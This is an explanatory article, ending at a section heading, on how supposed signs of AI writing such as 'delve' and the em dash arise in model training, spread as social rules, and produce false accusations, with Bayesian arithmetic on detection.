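# How beliefs about the signs of AI writing change human style and model training

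## What people take for signs of AI writing, and why it matters

A sign of AI writing, often called a tell, is a feature of a text that readers take, rightly or wrongly, as evidence that a machine wrote it. It may be a word such as "delve", a punctuation mark such as the em dash (a long dash), or a sentence pattern. People began to discuss these signs widely after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022.

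On 17 May 2026, the sportswear company Nike congratulated the tennis player Jannik Sinner in a short post on X, which Drucker (2026), in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*, reproduces in full. It ended: "This isn't just history — it's his story in the making." According to Creative Bloq's *How the em dash got caught in the crossfire*, a viral post then accused Nike of using a "GPT AI-ism" (GPT is OpenAI's name for its models), and the caption drew many critical comments. The accusation was based on the dash. Accusers could also have cited the "isn't just history, it's his story" construction, another well-known supposed sign of AI writing, and the list of three achievements in the previous sentence. But advertising copywriters used all of these devices long before chatbots existed, and no account of the affair gives evidence that a model wrote the line or includes a response from Nike.

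Other brands had similar trouble that spring. MediaPost's *The AI Accusation Era Is Here, And Brands Aren't Ready* lists accusations against Spotify, over an app icon, and LEGO, over a football commercial with real athletes in it, and argues that polish now makes people suspicious. Earlier in May, the Indiana Fever, a basketball team, had drawn a backlash over the text of a post. Front Office Sports (2026) had only the wording to go on and could not establish whether the team had used an AI tool for it. A source familiar with the matter did tell the outlet that someone had used AI to combine two pictures into a photograph in which a player's hand looked altered.

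### What a language model is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and writes by repeatedly making such predictions. Mustafa Ocal, a computer scientist whom Drucker interviewed, explains this to students using the word suggestions on a phone. When someone types "Tomorrow I will go to the", the phone offers "gym", "store" and "hospital" because those endings are the most frequent in its data. A language model does something similar on a far larger scale, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It picks each token at random from the likely ones, a procedure called sampling, so two people who ask the same question usually get different wording. Both answers still show the same overall habits because they come from the same set of probabilities.

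Developers train a large language model (LLM) in two broad stages. The model first learns from human text, much of it from the public web. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?* puts the share from web crawls at over 60% for early models such as GPT-3. In post-training, the model then learns from examples and scores how to answer a user. For part of this stage, people compare answers, as Willison (2024) notes in passing in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. The records of which answers they prefer are called preference data. Either stage can leave a model using a word or a punctuation mark more often than people do.

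### The best-known tells

Five features turn up on nearly everyone's list. The examples are invented.

- The word "delve": *This article delves into the history of the bicycle.*
- The em dash: *The cause was simple — nobody had read the manual.*
- "Not X but Y", with its relatives "not just X but Y" and "it isn't X, it's Y": *A kitchen is not a room but a place where memories begin.*
- Groups of three: *The new library is bright, welcoming and accessible.*
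- Stock transitions: *Moreover, it is important to note that prices may vary.*

Ocal's longer list includes "in the realm of", "a myriad of", "nuanced", "intricate" and "robust". All of this is ordinary English, and nothing in the form of a three-item list or a dash connects it to a machine. The connection is social, and *Sounds Like a Machine* (Linguist in the Wild, 2026) describes how it forms by applying the linguistic term "enregisterment", which Asif Agha introduced in 2003, to AI tells. People keep meeting a set of features in one kind of source until the features remind them of that source, as certain turns of phrase sound academic or Southern. People then begin to imitate, mock, avoid or police the features. A marked word is one that has gone through this process and become publicly known as a tell, as "delve" has.

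### How "delve" became a rule

Some of the evidence for treating "delve" as a sign of AI writing came from Jeremy Nguyen, a user of X, who found the word four times as often in medical and scientific publications in 2023 as in 2022. Reports such as The Decoder's *Statistics on an empty phrase show possible impact of ChatGPT on science* spread his result. Use of the word had also risen somewhat before 2023, which The Decoder tentatively attributed to spell checkers that suggest synonyms.

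A quarrel on X made the word "delve" notorious. On 7 April 2024 (the date given in Techpoint Africa's *3 reasons Africa needs its own AI strategy*), Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, posted about a stranger's email that proposed a new project and contained the word. Graham called it "a sign that text was written by ChatGPT". His first post drew over ten million views, according to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. In the same conversation, Ankita Gupta, who runs a software company, turned his remark into a filter. She listed more words, including "safeguard", "robust" and "demystify", and announced, "I am rejecting all content with any of these words." Someone else added seven more, including "crucial".

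Some news reports also overstated Graham's claim. TheCable (2024) and the headline of Pulse Nigeria's *Nigerians blast American influencer for claiming ‘delve’ is only used by ChatGPT* both had him claiming that only ChatGPT uses "delve", though both outlets quote his post, which calls the word a "sign" of ChatGPT's writing.

Most of the protest came from Nigerians, for whom "delve" is an ordinary word. One person quoted by TheCable said that people who grew up where English was not the spoken language learned it from writing, and so they use "written-first" words. Another predicted on 8 April that foreign students, whom some teachers already suspected of cheating, would now face accusations for writing "delve" and "unlock". Graham then argued, according to Pulse Nigeria, that formal language in emails and essays is usually a mistake. That may be sound advice about style, but it does not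 help identify who wrote a given email.

That July, the linguist Mark Liberman's Language Log post *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?* examined a study by Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, which had found "delves" in 25 times as many medical abstracts in 2024 as the earlier trend predicted. In PubMed, the main index of medical literature, forms of "delve" went from about 35 records per 100,000 in 2022 to 591 in 2024. If human authors had kept to their 2022 rate, the word would have come from a model in roughly 94 of every 100 of the 2024 records containing it, and Graham's suspicion would usually have been right about such records.

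Even at 591 per 100,000 records, "delve" was much rarer than model use, which Kobak's team estimated at 10% of abstracts or more. A reader who relied on that word alone would have found at most about one in seventeen of the abstracts whose authors had used models. The figures also describe only medical abstracts, so they are no basis for judging an email from Lagos, where people may use the word at a quite different rate.

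### How the em dash became a rule

The belief that em dashes are a sign of AI writing seems to have started with a complaint about ChatGPT. After the lifestyle writer Paul Skallas tweeted that frequent em dashes pointed to AI, Kate Lindsay, who writes the newsletter *Embedded*, traced the idea to a post from around November 2024 on OpenAI's developer forum. The user who posted it could not get ChatGPT to leave dashes out, even with the request saved in its memory; ChatGPT would agree and then use them again. By the end of that year, recruiters and LinkedIn posters were discussing the idea, Crick (2026) writes in *Who will speak for the em dash?* Crick credits Keith Houston, who wrote a book on punctuation marks, with tracing such complaints across LinkedIn, Reddit, Instagram and the OpenAI forum.

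In March 2025, the clothing brand PrettyLittleThing announced a rebrand in a post full of em dashes. Steber's *Gen Z Has Figured Out A Dead Giveaway That You're Using ChatGPT* quotes the top comment, which called including "the ChatGPT hyphen" insane. Daisy Reed and Sapna Rao, the hosts of the fashion and lifestyle podcast *LuxeGen*, took up this name for the em dash. Rao said, "I can always tell," and the two advised brands and students to remove the dashes before anyone saw them.

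The *LuxeGen* hosts' version of the rule included a detail that has mostly been dropped since. They said that people put a space on either side of the dash and ChatGPT leaves the spaces out. Steber tested this by asking ChatGPT to announce an imaginary rebrand. The first answer had no em dashes. Steber then asked for some, and the second answer had them without spaces. One trial proves little, but it fits the hosts' point about spacing and counts against the idea that a chatbot cannot write without em dashes. The spacing test would also have wrongly flagged some human text, because American publishers commonly set the dash without spaces. The dash in Nike's caption had a space on each side, so by the hosts' rule it should have counted in the company's favour.

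According to Connecticut Public's *Inside the unofficial movement to save the em dash* (2025), the transcript of a national radio report, the podcast clip brought the phrase into the mainstream, and months of opinion pieces followed. Some Reddit users asked whether they should stop using the em dash to avoid suspicion, while others organised to defend it. Crick found a campaign site, an arcade game and a petition to Harvard, but judged that the dash's defenders were losing.

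The belief had some basis. Freeburg, an independent researcher cited by the McGill Office for Science and Society, found that GPT-4.1 used em dashes 3.28 times as often as human writers in standard essays. Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who deal with a lot of machine text, still treat the mark with some care. In the passage of their guide quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), they compare model output with nonprofessional writing of the same genre, acknowledge that human editors and writers often use the dash, and advise readers to combine it with other indicators. Nike's accusers met none of these conditions, since they relied on one dash in professional advertising copy.

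### The loop

Beliefs of this kind affect the writing they describe. The process has five steps:

1. Models acquire habits. Training leaves a model with words and constructions that it produces more often than people do.
2. Readers notice the habits and make rules from them, such as "an em dash means ChatGPT".
3. People and institutions act on the rules. A student writing in The Stanford Daily's *In memory of ‘—’* (2025) gave up the em dash on learning that ChatGPT favoured it. Others, according to Pal (2026), in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, put errors into their prose on purpose. Teachers and reviewers run texts through detectors, software that estimates whether a machine wrote them.
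4. Laboratories change the models. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now obey a request to avoid em dashes, as Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reported, and by September 2026 the company's GPT-6 Astra used the mark 88% less often than people had before ChatGPT, by the count in Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*.
5. The rules go out of date, and readers look for new ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has almost stopped using the em dash, yet 2,548 other words, phrases and patterns are still at least twice as frequent in its articles as in comparable human ones, according to Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*. Graham, two years after "delve", was complaining of founders' emails in a "hard-hitting journalistic style", as quoted in The Decoder's *Paul Graham says AI-written founder emails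 feel like being lied to*.

Step 3 can also affect step 1 without any decision by a laboratory. Lia Erisson, the student who wrote the McGill Office for Science and Society article, stopped using dashes, semicolons and groups of three for fear of detectors, and expects models to stop using dashes as they train on newer text by people who have done the same. This forecast depends on avoidance, which means dropping a feature so as not to be taken for a machine or for someone who used one. Adoption works against it, because people also take up the words and phrasing that models favour, perhaps without noticing. Both can happen at once, in different people or with different words.

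### What the evidence has to settle

A student's farewell to the em dash shows that avoidance happens, but not how common it is. So it matters which steps researchers have measured. Counting words in model output is fairly easy, and so is testing readers on texts of known origin. Avoidance is harder to measure because a dash that someone decided against leaves no trace, so a researcher has to compare writing from before and after the belief spread and rule out other causes. Step 4 is similarly difficult to establish. A fall in a model's use of the dash is easy to count, but the count alone cannot show that public complaint caused it.

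How strong a tell is matters as much as whether it is real. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often it occurs in machine texts divided by how often it occurs in human ones. If a feature appears in 20% of machine essays and 5% of human essays, the ratio is four. Among 90 human essays and 10 machine ones, a teacher who relies on that feature will on average flag two machine essays and four or five human ones. The false positives, human essays wrongly judged to be machine-written, therefore outnumber the correct hits even though the tell is real.

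The people who wrote those essays are the ones harmed, and they may not be a random selection. Stephanie Busari, an editor at CNN, said during the "delve" dispute that people who learn English as a second language tend to speak it more formally, which would put them closer to the style that readers had begun to suspect. In the same BusinessDay report, the journalist Ruona Meyer said a brother on a postgraduate course had been accused of using ChatGPT. He had to write a paragraph in class on a question the lecturer had just asked, and the detector still flagged it as likely to be ChatGPT's. Another Nigerian, Farida Adamu, had watered down the writing in a thesis until the software stopped flagging it.

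## Where language models get their verbal habits

A language model gets its first habits from pre-training, the first of the two training stages, which fits the model's predictions to its training text. If "delves" follows "this article" once in every thousand cases, a well-trained model gives it a probability of about one in a thousand there and writes it about that often. Pre-training alone therefore tends to reproduce the habits of the text, but a word can still seem overused. The training text may contain more of it than the writing readers compare the model's output with, or a request for a scientific abstract may lead the model to imitate the style of one small part of that text.

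Post-training then changes how often the model uses particular words. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers that people or other models wrote. A word that is common in the examples becomes more likely in the model's answers, even if it is rare on the web.

Next come the preference data. Developers often use the raters' choices between two answers to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. The usual formula, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) sets out, links scores to choices:

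P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns the gap between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices, so if answers containing "delve" were chosen slightly more often, for whatever reason, they will tend to get slightly higher scores.

The scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, which can turn a faint preference into a strong habit. Developers normally add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the earlier model. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β), where r is an answer's score. Suppose raters choose the answer with "delve" 52% of the time. The gap in scores is ln(0.52 / 0.48), or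 0.08, and with β at 0.05 the odds in favour of the "delve" answer grow about fivefold.

Finally, Goedecke's *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* points out that newer models learn partly from the output of older ones, either because developers choose such text or because it is now all over the web. A word that one model overuses can reach the next model this way.

### The search for the cause of "delve"

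Any of these stages could have caused the overuse of "delve". To compare them in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) first needed a list of overused words that did not depend on readers' impressions. They searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts and found about 7,300 words that had become significantly more frequent between 2020 and 2024. Starting with the largest increases, they discarded words whose rise could be explained by events or scientific advances, such as "omicron", until they had 50 with no such explanation.

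Then they took 10,000 abstracts from 2020, had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise each one, and had it write a new abstract from the summary. This produced 9,953 machine abstracts to compare with the human ones. A word qualified as a "focal word" if it was among the 50 and ChatGPT used it significantly more than the human authors had. Twenty-one words qualified, including "delves", "showcasing", "underscores" and "intricate". "Mash" did not, although its use had risen tenfold.

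The training text did not explain the models' word choices well. ChatGPT's abstracts used the focal words far more often than Wikipedia, news text or preprint abstracts did. Lia Erisson of McGill University also started with this explanation and gave it up. In Erisson's small comparison, words were often more frequent in a collection that resembles AI training data than in a collection of popular media, but the difference was not significant. Juzek and Ward still suspected that training data had some influence, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models learned from.

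Another popular theory held that raters in countries such as Nigeria rewarded words common in their own English. Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, which samples national varieties, and found none in which the focal words were especially common. This is weak evidence against the theory, because most varieties have only about a million words in the corpus. In the 2020 medical abstracts, "delve" occurred 0.58 times per million words. If general English is similar, a variety that used the word five times as often would have only about three examples in the corpus.

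To separate the effects of pre-training from those of later training, Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 with the same architecture. One was a base model, and the other was a chat model that had also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They measured per-word entropy, which they take to be higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. For the base model, entropy was about the same for human abstracts (1.616) and ChatGPT abstracts (1.633). For the chat model, it was clearly lower for ChatGPT abstracts (0.886) than for human ones (1.051). This points to post-training rather than architecture, although the measure covers the whole style of a text and cannot isolate the effect of the focal words.

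An experiment with 201 people in India then tested whether raters like these words. Participants chose between an abstract with at least three focal words and one with none, and showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they significantly preferred the version without it, perhaps because they had already heard about the word. The design was also flawed because ChatGPT had to include particular words in the abstracts, whether or not they fit the study. Requiring "surpasses", for example, makes an abstract worse if nothing in the study surpassed anything. Juzek and Ward judged the experiment inconclusive and called for another.

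### The follow-up with raters

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compares Llama 3.2 Base with Llama 3.2 Instruct, the version with post-training. Both models were given the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and continued the text. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 occurrences per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, and the verb "underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of them were also significantly more common in its text than in the real second halves. For Llama, then, much of the overuse arises in post-training. The comparison cannot show which part of post-training is responsible, because Instruct had gone through both fine-tuning on examples and learning from preferences.

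For the new experiment, Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward discarded every version that contained one of the 21 best-known AI words, including "delve", and built 30 pairs from the rest. The two versions in each pair were nearly the same length, but one contained many of the words that Instruct uses more often than Base, and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the others from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in such regions. After they excluded inattentive participants, 4,039 choices remained.

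Raters chose the version rich in these words 52.4% of the time. The main test treats every choice as independent, and on that assumption chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. But the choices were not independent, since each person judged up to 20 pairs and the same 30 pairs came up repeatedly. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between raters and between pairs. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the result only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The experiment therefore supports the idea that raters like these words, but less firmly than the main test suggests. If the preference is real, it could matter despite being small, because reinforcement learning can greatly amplify small preferences.

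Raters chose the rich version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards and suggest that the word may have stood out to raters, as "delve" had in the earlier experiment. If so, public suspicion of a word can affect the preference data without a laboratory deciding that it should.

Working conditions may matter too. The experiment's participants earned $15 an hour, while raters hired by technology companies have received less than $2, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried raters use certain words as a shortcut for judging quality, and an experiment with better-paid participants may understate that effect.

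### What reward models favour

A reward model can exaggerate the tastes of the people whose choices it learned from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The reward models tested gave a higher score to the answer with a list 89.5% of the time and to the longer answer 60.1% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half of cases on jargon and vagueness, but in only about 15% on lists, because people liked lists too.

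Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in the preference data used to train their four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one of the two answers used list formatting, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn such an imbalance as a general rule and apply it where people would not.

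Correcting one bias in a reward model can create another. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models school mathematics problems with short correct, long correct and wrong answers. The oldest model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that bias, penalised length and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats this as a general problem in which correcting a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere.

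Fein and colleagues also found that the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", so training on their scores would favour a confident tone. Scores also rose or fell with how typical a text was of a particular language model's writing. The correlation was weak on average, around 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. A reward model that gives higher scores to one language model's style could pass that style on to other models trained with it.

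In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin phrase "bushi X, ershi Y", the counterpart of "not X but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers. They used five reward models to compare answers containing the phrase with copies that said "Y, not X" instead, keeping only pairs of equal general quality. Excluding ties, three of the reward models scored the original higher in 73% to 78% of pairs, one was nearly neutral, and one tended to score the copy higher. Each test involved fewer than 70 pairs.

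Peng and colleagues also tracked the phrase through the training of open models whose developers publish versions from several stages. In all five model families, the phrase was more frequent after supervised fine-tuning than before. Juzek and Ward had argued that instruction fine-tuning was not known to cause overuse, but this result gives some reason to doubt that it is harmless. In the two families with a published version from the next stage, which trains directly on preference pairs, the phrase became even more frequent.

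These rises are less certain than they look. In one model family, the phrase becomes less common after fine-tuning if the count excludes answers cut off by the length limit. In the preference data, the phrase appeared in 14.7% more chosen answers than rejected ones in one collection and 26.5% more in another, but the first figure is based on only 86 answers against 75. After Peng and colleagues adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text, neither collection showed a clear difference. The chosen answers may have included the phrase more often because they were longer.

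### Rival explanations for the em dash

People have proposed more theories about the em dash than about "delve", partly because models differ so much in how often they use it. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had twelve models write essays on everyday topics and counted the em dashes. The table compares some of the results with counts from human text. The methods differ, so only large gaps mean much.

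| Text | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | Freeburg |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | Freeburg |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | Freeburg |
| Two Llama models | 0 | Freeburg |
| Eight published human essays | 3.2 (range 0.3 to 17.1) | Freeburg |
| English text around 1860, the historical peak | 3.5 | Goedecke |
| English text in recent decades | 2.5 to 2.75 | Goedecke |
| Nigerian English sample | 0.2 | Goedecke |

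Goedecke's preferred explanation for the em dashes in AI writing is that models learned them from older books, which contain more dashes than newer ones. GPT-3.5 hardly used the dash, while GPT-4o used it about ten times as often. Between the two models, AI companies looked for more high-quality text. Court filings show that Anthropic began scanning printed books in February 2024. 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* recounts that the company bought millions of them and cut the pages from the bindings.

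The timing fits the theory that models learned their dashes from scanned old books, but the theory doesn't explain how many they use. Even at the peak around 1860, writers used only about 30% more dashes than writers do now, and GPT-4.1 uses three times as many as writers did at that peak. Goedecke calls the theory largely speculative. He does not know when OpenAI began scanning books, and he wonders why a model trained on old prose does not sound more like *Moby-Dick*.

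In the interview with Drucker, Mustafa Ocal gives a related explanation. He says that engineers score training sources for quality and that the celebrated writers who score highest use many dashes, but he cites no measurements. According to the interview, the models' default behaviour has also barely changed because the underlying data have not changed, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in dash use from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4.

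Freeburg proposes another source, Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type common on the technical web. On this account, models learn from Markdown to mark boundaries with dashes, and the em dash is the one such mark that also belongs in ordinary prose. When told to write plain prose without Markdown, GPT-4.1 dropped its headings and lists but kept most of its dashes. This fits the theory, but it would also happen if the model did not treat dashes as formatting. Freeburg's test of a Llama base model found four dashes in 8,186 words, well below the average of the human essays, which is little evidence that models favor dashes before later training. Freeburg concedes that the theory is hard to refute, since it attributes high rates to Markdown and low ones to later training.

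The explanation with the least support is that models picked up their dashes from the raters' variety of English. In the Nigerian English text that Goedecke checked, dashes were less than a tenth as common as in English generally. He checked only one collection, but the gap is large and the opposite of what we would expect if the habit came from the raters.

When the podcaster Theo Von asked about the dashes, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had added more because users liked them, and then, as 99% Invisible quotes him, "Now I think we have too many." Altman gave no figures and did not say how the company had done it. The differences between models also point to post-training, since companies that draw on similar web text produce models with rates from zero to over ten. The habit may have come from books or Markdown, but post-training probably determined how strong it became.

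### The goblins

No laboratory has published the training records that would establish why language models use "delve" and the em dash so often. But OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, draws on the company's own records to explain why its models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to include them in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked again.

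ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as a response without that personality. This was partly because the Nerdy instruction asked for playful language. Instructions alone would not explain why the habit grew from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined how the models were trained.

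OpenAI's investigators used Codex, the company's coding tool, to compare answers to the same task with and without words for creatures. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets they audited, it tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal was supposed to favour playfulness, and it unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors as well.

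The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but as the creature words became more frequent in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instruction. OpenAI also found many examples with these words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of those answers mention goblins, and developers then use such answers as examples for further training. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

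This is stronger evidence than anyone has for "delve", because it connects a particular reward to a particular word. But the data are internal, and OpenAI does not report training a second model without the reward to see whether "goblin" would still become more common. It also does not say how much of the spread came from reinforcement learning and how much from the reused answers.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. It also made three repairs:

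- It removed the reward signal that favoured the creatures.
- It filtered training data that contained the creature words.
- It added an instruction to Codex for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI needed the instruction because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did after the personality was gone. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such an instruction suppresses the words without changing what the model has learned. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the model to mention these creatures freely.

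## How readers make rules from these habits, and how often they are right

Enregisterment, the process that turns a model's habit into a recognised sign of AI writing, also happens with human speech. Asif Agha's original example was Received Pronunciation, the "posh" British accent. According to Linguist in the Wild's summary of the argument, the accent became associated with the upper class through boarding schools, railways, novels, newspapers and centuries of remarks about how different kinds of people talked, not because it was linguistically superior to other accents.

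A feature of speech can take on a new social meaning without changing form, as happened in Pittsburgh. Listeners used to hear "yinz" (the plural of "you") and "the car needs washed" mostly as signs of social class. Then people began to notice these forms as a set and print them on T-shirts, and they came to stand for the city.

The Reuters Institute reported that British members of parliament and political journalists had noticed more speeches beginning "I rise to speak", which some people attributed to ChatGPT. In August 2026, the linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro opened the University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* with a paragraph in the style of a chatbot, then revealed that no chatbot had written it. The trick depends on readers already knowing the style, and it shows that a person can produce that style at will.

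People can agree on what a style sounds like and still be wrong about who uses it. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) examines the reasons people give for suspecting that a text is AI-written. It draws on a survey of 74 high school and university students in Vermont and on 11,882 warning banners that English Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they believed to contain AI text. About half of the banners gave a reason.

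More than 90% of the students thought they could recognise AI writing at least sometimes, but they disagreed about the signs. Some cited flowery words and long sentences, while others cited plain words and short sentences. They also disagreed about whether grammatical mistakes or a lack of them pointed to AI. The students mostly found AI writing neutral and unemotional, while the Wikipedia editors complained that it was promotional and "too enthusiastic".

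Morgenstern and colleagues attribute this last difference to the setting. Friends who text each other expect feeling and encyclopedia editors expect neutrality, so each group suspects whatever seems out of place. That would also explain why so many answers contained "too" or "overly". But the two groups probably also saw different machine texts, and both may have described theirs correctly. The researchers did not check who had written the suspected pages, so their study cannot show how often the editors were right.

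Readers are still finding new signs of AI writing. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged passages from that year's research preprints. One leaned towards a machine author for 73% of the passages containing "rather than" and 34% of those without it. The other did so for 50% and 17%. Both knew what the study expected to find, but two annotators who did not know showed the same effect. These figures measure how often the annotators suspected a machine author, not how often they were right.

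### Wikipedia's list of signs

Many of the rules that readers use appear in Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing. Volunteers from WikiProject AI Cleanup maintain the guide. The group has tracked AI text on the site since late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. In the passage that FlowingData reproduces, the editors say the listed patterns come from "many thousands of instances" of AI text.

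A typical entry gives words to watch, an explanation and examples from Wikipedia. The entry on exaggerated significance lists "testament", "pivotal" and "underscores", and quotes an article that described the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". The editors say that models replace unusual facts with statistically common praise, so the inventor of a train-coupling device might become "a revolutionary titan of industry". The entries mostly give examples rather than frequencies, so readers cannot tell from them how strong each sign is.

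The editors warn that the list is advice and not Wikipedia policy, that it bans no words, and that some of the signs may not apply outside Wikipedia. They reject several popular signs as ineffective, including perfect grammar, "fancy" or formal prose, bland prose, and transition words on their own. They class "it's important to note" as a historical indicator, typical of models from 2022 to 2024. They also ask people not to treat the signs themselves as the problem, because fixing only the style can leave more serious problems in place and make them harder to find.

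Some entries concern traces of software, which can be much stronger evidence than style. For example, ChatGPT may add a tracking tag to the links it supplies. Such a tag proves that someone used ChatGPT, though perhaps only to find a source for a text they had written themselves. The editors also go by date, ruling out AI for any edit made before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, though they acknowledge that some of this older writing looks convincingly machine-made.

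The guide and the accusations influence each other. Features that editors cite as reasons for a warning banner enter the guide, and editors then use the guide's wording in later accusations. Morgenstern and colleagues found 66 people who had both edited the guide and placed banners. The reasons became shorter over 2026, typically naming five features in January and two in August, and from July many were only a link to the group's noticeboard. Three editors placed about 70% of the banners, but the other editors also shifted towards bare links, though later and less strongly.

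People also use the list well beyond Wikipedia. Humanizer, a popular add-on for AI agents, turns it into a numbered set of patterns to remove from a text, although the editors compiled it for Wikipedia alone and insist that it is not a set of rules.

### The arithmetic of a tell

How much a tell proves about a particular text depends on its likelihood ratio and on how common machine texts were in the first place. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning here the probability that a machine wrote the text divided by the probability that a person did:

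odds after seeing the tell = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a feature appears in 60% of machine texts and 30% of human texts, and one text in five is machine-written. The likelihood ratio is 60/30, or 2, so finding the feature in a text doubles the odds that a machine wrote it, from 20/80, or 1/4, to 1/2. The probability rises from 20% to 33%, and the author is still more likely to be a person.

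Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 texts, 12 of the 20 machine texts and 24 of the 80 human texts contain the feature. A reader who relies on it will suspect 36 texts and be right about 12. If a text lacks the feature, the probability that a machine wrote it falls from 20% to 12.5%, because 40% of machine texts and 70% of human texts lack it, a ratio of 4/7.

A feature this weak can still help researchers study large collections, because a small difference shows up clearly over thousands of texts. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, calls the dash "a population-level marker, not a per-paper detector".

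The advice to look for a combination of signs rests on the sound idea that several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. Suppose one text in five is machine-written, and two features each appear in 60% of machine texts and 30% of human ones. Suppose also that, within each group, having one feature doesn't change the chance of having the other. Both features then appear together in 36% of machine texts and 9% of human texts. The pair is four times as common in machine texts, and a text with both has a 50% chance of being machine-written. With five such features, the full set is 32 times as common in machine texts, and the probability rises to 89%.

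Multiplying the ratios in this way is correct only if the features occur independently within each group, and tells often don't. Someone who writes "moreover" may well also write "crucial", because both belong to formal English. Suppose 80% of the texts with one feature also have the other, in both the machine and human groups. The pair then appears in 48% of machine texts and 24% of human texts. The ratio is still 2 and the probability still 33%, so the second feature adds no evidence, but a reader who multiplied the ratios would put the probability at 50%. This mistake most affects people whose ordinary style contains several tells, as the Nigerians who objected to the "delve" rule said theirs did. Avoiding it requires counting how often the whole combination occurs in each group.

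Wikipedia's editors make a different mistake in their guide. They cite research showing that heavy users of language models judge correctly about 90% of the time, and conclude that someone like this who tags ten pages has probably made one false accusation. But the share of false tags also depends on how many of the pages the tagger checked were machine-written. If one in ten was, and the tagger judges 90% of each kind correctly, checking 100 pages will produce nine correct tags and nine false ones. The guide's estimate would hold if about half the pages were machine-written. That may be realistic for someone who checks only pages that already seem suspicious, but not for someone who checks pages at random.

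### What the models overused in July 2026

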